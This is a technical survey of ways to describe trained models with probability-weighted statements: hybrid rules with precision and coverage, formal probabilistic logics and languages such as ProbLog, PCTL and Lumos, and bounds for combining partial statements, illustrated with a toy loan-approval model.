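# Probability-Weighted Descriptions of Model Behaviour: Combining Logical and Statistical Summaries

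## What a probability-weighted description of a model is

A probability-weighted description of a trained model is a statement of how likely the model's output is to have a certain property when the input meets a certain condition. One example is "The model approves 90% of applicants whose first score is at least 0.8." Researchers who extract rules from classifiers, verify neural networks or certify chatbots all write such statements, but they use different names for them. No standard method exists for producing them.

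### Models, activations and inputs

A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The input may be a few numbers about a loan applicant, the pixels of an image or the text of a prompt. The output may be a decision, a class label or the next word. A neural network computes its function in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The neurons' outputs are called the network's activations.

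A predicate is a condition that is true or false of something, such as a model's inputs, activations or outputs. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) build predicates from neurons that are "on" (value above zero) or "off" (value zero). Their running example is a tiny network with two input numbers. In its first hidden layer, one neuron subtracts the second input from the first and another adds the two, each followed by ReLU. When the difference neuron is on and the sum neuron is off, only one neuron in the next layer is active. That neuron raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2, so the network always predicts class 1. This on/off pattern is a predicate on activations, but it also defines a region of inputs where the first number exceeds the second and their sum is at most zero.

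The remaining component is the input distribution D, which specifies how likely each possible input is. Every probability in a description is relative to D, and D is often the least reliable part. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, specify D exactly, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, treats the distribution as hypothetical and uses a dataset to stand in for it. Real traffic cannot be deduced from a model's weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, points out that how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice has to be measured.

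### Logical, statistical and hybrid summaries

Let A be a predicate on inputs and B a predicate on outputs. The purely logical summary is that every input that meets A produces an output that meets B. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents the usual form as a pair of predicates and gives a typical example. A holds for all inputs within a small distance of a reference input, and B holds when the network assigns them the same label as the reference. A verifier, a program that tries to prove such statements, either confirms the statement or returns a counterexample. A single counterexample refutes the statement, whether it is a rare exception or one of millions.

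The purely statistical summary drops A and reports only the probability that f(x) meets B when x comes from D. It allows for exceptions but doesn't show where they occur.

A hybrid description keeps the condition and attaches a probability to it:

l ≤ P( f(x) meets B | x meets A ) ≤ u, for x from D

The bar reads "given", and l and u are a lower and an upper limit, which coincide when someone knows the probability exactly. Alongside goes the coverage P(A), the probability that an input meets A at all. Without it a reader cannot tell whether the statement concerns half of all inputs or one in a billion. (If P(A) is zero, the conditional probability is undefined.)

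Gopinath and colleagues suggest this form as a fallback for large networks, where a proof about every input may be infeasible. One could then aim to guarantee that B holds, given A, with at least some threshold probability. McMillan starts from the probabilistic form. In one of McMillan's illustrations, a network that reads handwritten digits outputs "7" with probability 0.95, given a condition on only two units in the second layer: one has activation at most 0.2 and the other at least 3.5.

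If A is true of every input, the hybrid description reduces to the statistical one. If l and u are both 1, it almost reduces to the logical one, but it still permits exceptions that have probability zero under D, and an attacker who picks inputs by hand could choose one of them.

### A toy approval model

A simple model illustrates the difference. It takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and approves when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability of any region of the unit square is its area. The model approves on the triangle above the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which is half the square, so its overall approval rate is 0.5.

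The rule "if x₁ is at least 0.8, the model approves" applies to a strip with area 0.2. For a given x₁ in the strip, approval requires x₂ to be at least 1 − x₁, which happens with probability x₁. Since x₁ averages 0.9 across the strip, the rule holds on 90% of the inputs it applies to. If the rule also requires x₂ to be at least 0.2, it always holds, because x₁ + x₂ can no longer fall below 1, and its coverage is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The excluded corner (x₁ at least 0.8, x₂ below 0.2) has area 0.04, and the model approves exactly half of it.

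A purely logical summary can contain the longer rule but not the shorter one, because the input (0.85, 0.1) is a counterexample. This omits useful information, since a reader who knows only x₁ would want to know that the shorter rule holds 90% of the time.

Suppose next that the population changes while the model stays the same: x₂ now runs uniformly from 0 to 0.5.

| Condition | Coverage | Share approved | Coverage after the change | Share approved after the change |
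|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |

The rule without exceptions remains true however D changes, though its coverage shrinks. The 90% figure falls to 80%, and no one could have predicted that drop from the model's internals.

### Precision, coverage and fidelity

The "share approved" in the table is the rule's precision, which is the share of inputs meeting the condition for which the model does what the rule predicts. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, formally define precision and coverage for Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time with a rule. Their D consists of perturbed copies of the single input being explained. A precision of 0.95 over that D describes the model's behaviour on inputs close to the original, and may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the inputs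 it receives in use.

Rules with higher precision usually have lower coverage. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, and the Anchors search picks conditions that raise precision. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, therefore looks for the shortest rule that reaches a target precision. But adding a condition can also lower precision. In the toy model, adding "x₂ below 0.2" to "x₁ at least 0.8" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5.

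Obregon (2026) notes in *RCProb* that the literature also calls precision "rule accuracy" and "confidence", and computes it against the true class labels in the data. This differs from agreement with the model's output, because a rule can predict a bad model's output perfectly and still get the true labels wrong. When the aim is to describe a model, precision should be computed against the model's output.

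The number also depends on which data are used to measure it. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules over activations and then either checks them on fresh data or sends them to a solver for proof. One of the rules, for the digit 2, held on all 917 training images that met its condition, but its precision on test images was 94.66%.

Fidelity measures how often a whole summary's predictions agree with the model's actual outputs. It requires a prediction for every input, so a lone rule needs a default such as "otherwise, the model rejects". With that default, the shorter toy rule agrees with the model on 0.66 of the square, 0.18 through correct approvals and 0.48 through correct rejections. The longer rule also scores 0.66, from 0.16 and 0.50. The two summaries therefore tie on fidelity, even though the longer rule has no exceptions and the shorter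 one fails a tenth of the time. Obregon notes that a set of rules may reproduce a model's decisions and still give poor probabilities. In the toy example, labelling the shorter rule "99%" would leave its summary's fidelity at 0.66.

### Where the probability comes from

The toy model is deterministic, so the same applicant always gets the same decision. Its decisions have probabilities only because applicants are drawn at random from D. The region of approved inputs is fixed, and the probability of approval is the weight D puts on that region. Wu and Hilton treat language models in the same way. They run the model at temperature 0, where it always outputs the highest-scoring token, so the only randomness is in the inputs. They then study how often random inputs produce a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

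In ordinary use, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so even a fixed prompt has a distribution of responses. The probability of any one response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) bounds the probability that the response to one fixed prompt satisfies a property, without using D. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. It finds that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including queries the model refuses most of the time.

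Confusing these two sources can lead to misjudging risk. Suppose two chatbots both give a harmful answer 1% of the time. The first always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while the second has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. A user who sends one random prompt faces the same risk from both. But someone who picks a random prompt and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first chatbot and a 63% chance from the second.

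Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity. The total variance of a model's score equals the variance across questions (data variance) plus the average variance across repeated answers to the same question (prediction variance). All of the first chatbot's variance is data variance, and all of the second's is prediction variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that setting the temperature to zero may simply move variance from the answers to the questions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. At temperature 0 it might always get the first right and the second wrong. The average score is still 0.5 and the total variance still 0.25, but the prediction variance has dropped from 0.24 to 0 and the data variance has risen from 0.01 to 0.25.

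One can treat the random draw as an extra input ε and write f(x, ε). The hybrid definition then applies unchanged, but the description must specify whether its probability is taken over x, ε or both.

Uncertainty about the estimate is different because it concerns what an investigator knows. The precision of "x₁ at least 0.8" is exactly 0.9, but somebody who tests 100 random inputs from the strip may see 87 approvals, or 93. Testing more inputs narrows that spread without changing the precision. Wang gives an example with a deterministic model. If the model is right on half of all possible true/false questions, its score on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a rival's lead of two questions is weak evidence that the rival is better.

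All of these can appear in one sentence. Wadhwa and colleagues report, for five language models and three safety tasks, that with 95% confidence at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution are risky. The 42% is a share of inputs. A context is "risky" if the probability of an acceptable response, which reflects the model's own randomness, falls below a set threshold. The 95% reflects uncertainty from sampling the contexts.

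### How firm the numbers are

The numbers in a description can differ greatly in how well they are supported. Proved bounds are limits between which the true probability certainly lies. For the precision of "x₁ at least 0.8", the bounds are 0.8 and 1, because the rule without exceptions fills four-fifths of the strip. A confidence interval is a range computed from samples by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. If 100 tests produce 90 approvals, the 95% interval is roughly 0.82 to 0.95. A heuristic estimate is an unproved best guess deduced from the model's structure, and it can be revised when someone points out more structure. Replacing x₁ with its average of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.9, which happens to be exactly right here.

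In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) prefer proved bounds to confidence intervals for high-risk applications. That seems right where such bounds are feasible to compute and tight enough to be useful, since bounds of 0 and 1 are certain for any probability but uninformative.

### What people use the descriptions for

One use of a probability-weighted description is to specify how a model should behave. Engineers usually build safety-critical software to written requirements, but a neural network learns from examples and often has none. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the requirement that a model's response be safe with probability at least 0.99 on a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. They argue that practical certification has to be statistical because isolated failures are inevitable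 across so large a space of inputs.

Auditors need the conditional part most. Boetius and colleagues treat demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires the ratio of P(yes | disadvantaged group) to P(yes | advantaged group) to reach a threshold, commonly 0.8. Approval rates of 45% and 60% would give a ratio of 0.75 and fail, which the overall approval rate would not reveal. Chaudhary and colleagues audited the vision-language model Qwen-VL as a driving assistant and found that its responses were unsafe with probability at least 90% for right turns in rain. An average over all driving scenes could easily hide this result.

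People also want to know how often a failure will occur once a model is in wide use. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployments that handle billions a day. A failure with probability one in ten million will almost certainly not show up in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will happen about 100 times a day in a deployment that handles a billion queries daily.

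Errors in such an estimate are not equally harmful in both directions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate can raise false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. In their experiments, the ranking of estimation methods depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, so the best method may depend on how much worse one considers an underestimate to be. A good estimate can also become inaccurate if D changes. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs very rare in training can become much more common later, especially when users search for them on purpose, as with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

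ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes a more ambitious use, estimating the probability of a catastrophic output and training the model to lower it. The training process would also keep adjusting the input distribution D to make catastrophes more likely. The estimate would therefore have to stay accurate while optimisation changes both the model and D, which is much harder than being accurate once for a fixed model.

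## Formal languages for writing such descriptions

For a program to check a statement such as "the model approves 90% of high-income applicants", or derive another from it, the statement must be in a language with a fixed grammar and exact meanings. Several research communities have built such languages, mostly for purposes other than describing neural networks. The languages differ mainly in where the probability appears: in an inequality, on a rule, on a set of possible futures, in a sampling program or in a fitted weight.

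### Logics with probability and expectation constraints

The closest match to the hybrid form l ≤ P(B | A) ≤ u is a logic whose formulas are inequalities between probabilities. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, start from an earlier logic of this kind. Its basic formulas look like this:

a₁ℓ(φ₁) + … + aₖℓ(φₖ) ≥ b

Each φ is an ordinary true-or-false formula, ℓ(φ) stands for its probability, and the a's and b are integers. "And", "or" and "not" join these inequalities into larger formulas. A set of possible worlds and a probability distribution over them give the formulas their meaning: ℓ(φ) is the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true. To describe a model, one can treat each input as a world and use the input distribution D.

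The grammar has no symbol for "given", so a statement about conditional probability has to be rearranged. "B holds with probability at least 0.9, given A" becomes 10ℓ(A ∧ B) − 9ℓ(A) ≥ 0, where ∧ means "and". In the toy approval model, let A be "x₁ is at least 0.8" and B be "the model approves". Then ℓ(A ∧ B) is 0.18 and ℓ(A) is 0.2, so the left side is zero and the formula is true. The formula would also be true if no input met A, which is another reason to state the coverage alongside it. Here, the coverage is written as 5ℓ(A) = 1.

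Halpern and Pucella replace ℓ with an expected value e, which applies to weighted sums of formulas. Suppose a lender counts a cost of 5 for approving somebody who defaults (p) and 1 for rejecting somebody who would have repaid (q). "The expected cost is at most 0.3" becomes 10e(5p + q) ≤ 3. If D is a single distribution, e is only a convenient shorthand, because e(5p + q) equals 5ℓ(p) + ℓ(q). It matters more when we know only that D belongs to some set of distributions, and e means the lowest expected value across the set. Halpern and Pucella give two such sets that agree on the lowest probability of every event, but the lowest expected value of a variable with values 1, 2 and 3 is 13/8 in one and 11/8 in the other. Probability bounds alone therefore don't always determine the bounds on average cost when D is uncertain.

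The logic has a short list of axioms, including additivity (the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values) and monotonicity (if one quantity never exceeds another, neither does its expected value). These axioms imply the lower bound of 0.8 from the previous section, given the coverage of the two toy rules and the fact that the longer one has no exceptions. The axioms are sound and complete, so they prove exactly the formulas that are true under all distributions. Deciding whether any distribution satisfies a given formula is NP-complete, so it can be slow in the worst case, but it is no harder than deciding whether a formula of plain propositional logic is satisfiable.

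*Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to statements about all individuals. Its knowledge bases contain logical constraints and expectation constraints. A logical constraint, such as "every individual's height is at least 0", must hold with probability 1. An expectation constraint, such as "everyone except Alex has an expected height of at least 60 inches", must hold for the true expected value, not just approximately for a sample average.

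To check whether the constraints are consistent, their method searches for an algebraic contradiction. Suppose somebody describes a loan model with three statements: it approves only high-income applicants, at most 30% of applicants have a high income, and it approves at least half of all applicants. Let s be 1 for a high-income applicant and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 for an approved applicant and 0 otherwise. The statements require s − y to be at least 0 for every applicant, and 0.3 − s and y − 0.5 to be at least 0 on average. But

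5(s − y) + 5(0.3 − s) + 5(y − 0.5) = −1

and quantities that are never negative on average can't add up to −1, so no distribution fits all three statements. In general the multipliers of the logical constraints may be sums of squared polynomials. For a fixed limit on their degree, and with bounds on all the quantities involved, a solver can find such a refutation in polynomial time if one exists. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the statements are consistent, because a refutation may need a higher degree.

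Ge and colleagues also add evidence from partly observed examples. A single violation refutes a logical constraint, while expectation constraints come from sample averages with confidence intervals.

Both logics allow only linear combinations of probabilities or expected values. They can't state that two events are independent, because that requires multiplying two unknown probabilities. They can express demographic parity, the fairness criterion from the previous section, only if the groups' shares of the population are known, because otherwise comparing the two groups' approval rates isn't a linear constraint.

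### Probabilistic logic programs

A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules. ProbLog attaches probabilities to them. In an example from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5. Either event sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if it goes off and she hears it. Each fact with a probability is independently true or false. Every combination of these truth values is a possible world, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its values. The probability of a query is the sum over the worlds where it is true. Mary calls with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the worlds with both a burglary and an earthquake twice and give 0.15. ProbLog avoids this by turning the query into a logical formula and compiling it into a circuit of additions and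 multiplications that counts each world once.

Rules can carry labels too:

`0.9::approve(X) :- high_income(X).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and X stands for any applicant. The label 0.9 is the probability that this particular clause produces an approval when the applicant has a high income. The overall approval rate for high-income applicants can be higher, because other clauses can also produce approvals. Suppose the program also contains `0.5::approve(X) :- long_employment(X).` An applicant who meets both conditions is refused only if neither clause produces an approval, so the probability of approval is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If half of the high-income applicants also have long employment, the approval rate among high-income applicants is 92.5%. Copying measured frequencies into the labels can therefore produce a program with the wrong frequencies.

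A deterministic model has no switches, so each switch in a ProbLog program that describes one represents whatever the program leaves out about the applicant, and the assumption that switches are independent may be wrong. Plain ProbLog also can't express "at least 0.9" or leave a probability unspecified, because a complete program assigns one exact probability to every query, including queries its author never considered.

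Manhaeve and colleagues' extension, DeepProbLog, lets a neural network supply the labels. In their main example, a network reads images of handwritten digits and a logical rule adds the digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1, and gives the second image probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for the same digits. The probability that the digits sum to 1 is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. This result follows correctly from the network's outputs, but if the network is overconfident about digits, the program's probabilities for sums will be wrong too.

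Users may also want to know what would happen if they changed something, for example whether raising an applicant's income would lead to approval. ProbLog can compute an answer: delete every clause that could make the statement true, add the statement as a fact and run the query again. For a program learned from data the answer may be meaningless, because programs with different causal directions can produce the same distribution. Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, work out when this problem disappears. They draw an arrow from each cause in a clause to its effect and require three things:

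- The arrows form no cycles.
- The graph is faithful, meaning that it accounts for every independence in the distribution.
- The graph is orientable, meaning that every graph implying the same independences has its arrows pointing the same way.

Any other program that has the same distribution and is also acyclic and faithful then gives the same answers about interventions.

These conditions are hard for a description of a model to meet. Exact rules often violate faithfulness. If A fully determines B and B influences C, then once A is known, B is constant and looks independent of C. Wurm and colleagues therefore exclude labels of exactly 1 and move deterministic relationships into a background database, which is awkward for a summary meant to combine exact and probabilistic rules. However, somebody describing a model already knows that inputs cause outputs, and the method accepts arrows fixed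 in advance. Omitting a feature can still cause errors. If the model actually uses postcode, which correlates with income, a program that mentions only income will predict approvals fairly well but wrongly predict the effect of raising someone's income.

### Probabilistic temporal logic

An AI agent that takes many steps needs statements about sequences. The standard choice is Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), whose formulas describe the states of a Markov chain. A typical one is

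P(F≤10 success) ≥ 0.95

The formula P≥0.95 [F≤10 success] is true of a state if the paths that start there and reach success within 10 steps have a total probability of at least 0.95. F≤10 means "at some point within 10 steps". Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise tries again. It fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so it succeeds within 10 steps with probability of about 0.972 and the formula holds. If the success probability per step is 0.25, the total is about 0.944 and the formula fails. Formulas can also be nested, for example to require that, with probability at least 0.95, the agent soon reaches a state from which recovery has probability at least 0.9.

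Each PCTL inequality compares one probability with a fixed number, so it can't state that one probability exceeds another. Basic PCTL also has no expected values. Reasoning from one formula to another is much harder than in Halpern and Pucella's logic. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula is true in some Markov chain, or in all of them, and that no sound and complete system of axioms can exist. The first question is undecidable even for finite chains, according to *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024), which constructs formulas that simulate a simple computer with two counters. A model checker, a program that tests formulas against a given system, can still evaluate a formula on a given finite chain. The difficulty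 arises when someone has a collection of PCTL statements but no chain to test them on.

Writing the correct formula may be the bigger practical obstacle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines safety properties of agents' plans in PCTL and related logics. The survey reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language were semantically correct. That language is not PCTL, and the survey rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very uncertain. Still, a checker will check a mistranslated requirement as written, and the user may never notice the error.

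### Lumos

In Lumos, a language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed for certifying language model systems, each statement is a program that generates a random test case, runs the model and records whether the behaviour was acceptable. The statement's probability is the chance that one run records a success.

One example program tests whether a vision-language model can identify when a car must brake in the rain. It begins with a graph whose nodes include the car, a barrier, an empty road and rain, with text labels that the program can insert into prompts. The line `estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson"` specifies 200 runs and a 95% confidence interval, computed by the Clopper-Pearson method. In each run, `sample` chooses between the barrier and the empty road, using weights from a function called `meas`. `format` then writes the chosen scene into a text command, and `tool-call` passes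 that command to a driving simulator, which returns an image. The program prompts the model with the image and a question about whether the vehicle needs to stop. The correct answer is yes if `sample` chose the barrier and no otherwise. A judge function compares the model's reply with the correct answer, and `toEstimate` records the result.

The same constructs can express complicated requirements. For conversations, a program can walk through a graph of related harmful questions, include the earlier exchanges in each new prompt and require every reply to be safe. To test for bias, it can send two prompts that differ only in whether an engineer is male or female and have the judge compare the replies. The recorded value can also be a number, such as a bound that BEAVER computes for a single prompt.

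The confidence interval is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed. Lumos restarts the program from the same state each time, but it also needs every external tool to keep no memory between runs and to behave the same way throughout. If a provider updated a hosted judge partway through, the runs would no longer be identically distributed. The program also estimates how often the judge accepts the reply. If the judge makes mistakes, this differs from how often the reply is acceptable. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the judge and leave the design of better judges to others.

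Lumos treats the model as a black box, so it cannot refer to activations. The condition A is built into the sampling code, so a reader has to study the graph and the weights to see which inputs a result covers. Writing the code seems manageable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct programs for all the specifications in the paper, though the researchers had to revise their English descriptions up to three times.

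### English predicates with weights

Some conditions that matter for language models, such as "asks for medical advice", have no obvious formal definition. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, keep the condition in English and let a language model decide whether it is true of a given text. Each predicate φ then yields a 1 or a 0, and a numerical weight w determines how much it counts. The basic form is a distribution over a collection of texts:

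p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x))

In their example, "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3. A sports text in another language is then e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as an English text about something else.

Logistic regression is the useful version for describing a model's behaviour. In it, the weighted sum of the predicates gives the log-odds of an outcome. Suppose the outcome is "users prefer model M's answer", with even odds when no predicate is true. A weight of 0.7 on "asks an open-ended question" doubles the odds, giving a probability of about 0.67. A weight of −1.1 on "contains code" divides the odds by three, giving 0.25. If both are true, the odds are two to three and the probability is 0.4.

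Finding good predicates is the hard part, since one can't do gradient descent on English sentences. Zhong and colleagues first represent each predicate as a direction in a space of text embeddings (lists of numbers that encode meaning) and optimise the direction. They then show a language model texts sorted along it, ask for descriptions of what changes, and keep the description that fits best. On a classification benchmark with known predicates, the method recovered these predicates with an average F1 score (a measure of overlap, at most 1) of 0.73, against 0.51 for simply prompting a model for predicates. When they applied the method to user votes, they found that Llama-3-70B did better than Claude-3-Opus on open-ended questions and worse on technical ones and on queries with code, even though the two had similar overall ratings.

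Later work fits similar weighted models to the choices of language models, though not always with English predicates. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how models decide which of two entities has the higher value on a numerical attribute. For the smallest models, a logistic regression on three surface cues predicted the choice better than the numbers the models gave for the two entities. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights on 87 attributes to the verdicts of language models that grade answers. Correctness had less weight than following instructions in Gemma-4-31B's verdicts, and less than empathy in Gemma-3-27B's. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a fitted model predicted held-out choices well, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61.0% of the time. The mismatch doesn't establish which account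 is wrong, because the decisive attribute is also a product of the fit.

Weights are easy to overinterpret. Zhong and colleagues note that their predicates are sometimes redundant, and when two predicates are true of nearly the same texts, the fit can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. The form also can't express an exact rule, because a probability of 1 would need an infinite weight. It multiplies the odds for each predicate separately, so a behaviour that appears only when two conditions occur together needs another predicate for the combination.

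### One vector per neuron, with two readings

The languages so far describe what a model does. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a logical and probabilistic way to describe single neurons. They take a finite set of situations, such as 1,024 labelled images of digits, and record the neuron's activation in each. This list of numbers is the neuron's "reasons vector".

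The logical reading of a neuron is a proposition, the set of situations in which its activation is positive. The probabilistic reading multiplies the prior probability of each situation by e raised to the activation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a neuron might have activations 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four equally likely images, the first two of which show a 3. Its proposition is "the image is one of the first two", which in this example is equivalent to "the image shows a 3". Its distribution raises the probability of a 3 from 0.5 to 0.88. Hornischer and Leitgeb define the strength of this support as half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds rise, which is exactly 1 here. For a group of neurons, they add the activation vectors.

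They tested the reading on a small digit-recognition network by changing the activations of 20 neurons at a time. Altering the neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit always changed the prediction for every digit except 1. This is weak evidence on its own, since a large enough change to 20 neurons might disrupt the prediction whatever they represent. Making the network predict a chosen digit is a harder test, and it worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

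The 0.88 does not measure how often the network does anything, so no set of test inputs could confirm or refute it. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. In the example, the activations would become 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the 0.88 would become 0.98, but the proposition would stay the same. The logical reading therefore seems more robust, and the strengths are better suited to comparing neurons within one network than to serving as probabilities.

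### What can check a statement

| Language | What carries the probability | Who or what can check a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation logics | Inequalities on probabilities and expected values | A proof from the axioms, or a solver that looks for contradictions |
| ProbLog and DeepProbLog | Labels on facts and clauses, or a network's outputs | The ProbLog engine for what follows from the labels; data for whether they fit the model |
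| PCTL | A threshold on the total probability of a set of paths | A model checker, given a Markov chain |
| Lumos | The share of program runs that end in success | A statistical procedure, given sampled runs and a reliable judge |
| Weighted English predicates | Fitted weights | A language model for each predicate; held-out data for the weights |
| Reasons vectors | Activations used as exponents | Anyone who can run the network and alter its activations |

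## How partial statements combine into one probability

A description of a model usually contains several statements, but readers often want one number, such as the overall approval rate or the probability of approval for an applicant who meets two rules at once. Sometimes they can calculate it from the statements alone, but often it also depends on how the conditions overlap or vary together. If the description doesn't include that information, someone has to measure it, make an assumption about it, or accept a range of possible values for the probability.

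### Regions that don't overlap

The simplest case is a set of conditions A₁ to Aₙ that divide the inputs into separate regions, so that every input falls into exactly one. The law of total probability then gives

P(B) = P(A₁) × P(B | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(B | Aₙ)

Each term multiplies a region's coverage by the share of its inputs on which B holds. In the toy approval model, the model approves 25% of applicants with x₁ below 0.5 and 75% of the rest. Each group has coverage 0.5, so the overall approval rate is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5. This step requires only that all the numbers refer to the same input distribution D, so no independence assumption is needed.

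Ranges combine the same way. If the rates in the two halves lie between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8, the overall rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Inputs that no rule covers can add anything from zero to their full weight to the overall rate. For example, the toy model always approves when x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ at least 0.2, and always rejects when x₁ is below 0.2 and x₂ below 0.8. Each rule covers 0.16 of the square, so the approval rate must be between 0.16 and 0.84.

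A reader can also use the formula to adjust for a new population without running the model again. If 80% of applicants now have x₁ of at least 0.5, the approval rate becomes 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.65. This holds only if the mix of applicants within each half stays the same. If x₂ ran from 0 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, the rates in the two halves would change to 0 and 0.5.

### Overlapping rules and double counting

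Suppose one rule predicts approval with precision 0.75 when x₁ is at least 0.5, and another predicts it with precision 0.8 when x₁ is at least 0.6. An applicant with x₁ = 0.7 meets both rules. The model approves 80% of such applicants, because everyone who meets the second rule also meets the first, so the first adds no information. Treating the rules as independent causes of approval, so that the model rejects only if both fail, would give 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95, which is too high because it counts a high x₁ twice.

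The same calculation is correct for ProbLog's labels, but not for measured precisions, which already include approvals that happen for any reason.

No other formula can fix this, because the two precisions don't determine the combined precision. The rules "x₁ is at least 0.5" and "x₂ is at least 0.5" each have precision 0.75, and the model approves every applicant who meets both, so their combined precision is 1. If the second rule restated the first, the combined precision would be 0.75.

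An ordered rule list avoids double counting by using only the first rule whose condition an input meets:

1. If x₁ is at least 0.6, the probability of approval is 0.8.
2. Otherwise, if x₁ is at least 0.5, it is 0.55.
3. Otherwise, it is 0.25.

The second number is 0.55 because only applicants with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6 reach the second rule. The list therefore defines three separate regions, and the total is again 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. Using the original 0.75 in the second rule would give 0.52. The drawback is that each number depends on all the rules above it, so deleting or moving one rule means measuring others again.

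Alternatively, one can split the inputs by every combination of conditions and measure each cell separately. But 20 conditions can produce more than a million cells, and most of them may contain no test data. One needs either bounds or an assumption for the empty cells.

### Bounds for unknown dependence

The Fréchet bounds give the possible range when we know how often A and B each occur but not how often they occur together. If their probabilities are a and b, then

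max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

Two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, the probability that both occur is at least the excess. These bounds can't be improved without further information, because some form of dependence between the events attains each one.

Even knowing only the direction of the dependence between two events helps in combining their probabilities. Events are positively correlated if each makes the other more likely, and negatively correlated if each makes the other less likely. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) uses this in its system, Praline. The table applies Praline's rules to two events in the toy model: "the model approves" (probability 0.5) and "x₁ is at least 0.8" (probability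 0.2).

| Known dependence | Both events | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Negative correlation | 0 to 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Independence | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Positive correlation | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| True value | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The rule's precision is the probability of both events divided by the coverage, 0.2. If nothing is known about the dependence between the events, the precision can be anything from 0 to 1, so an overall approval rate of 50% does not limit the precision of a rule that covers a fifth of applicants. For a rule that covers 60% of applicants, the same approval rate limits the precision to between 1/6 and 5/6.

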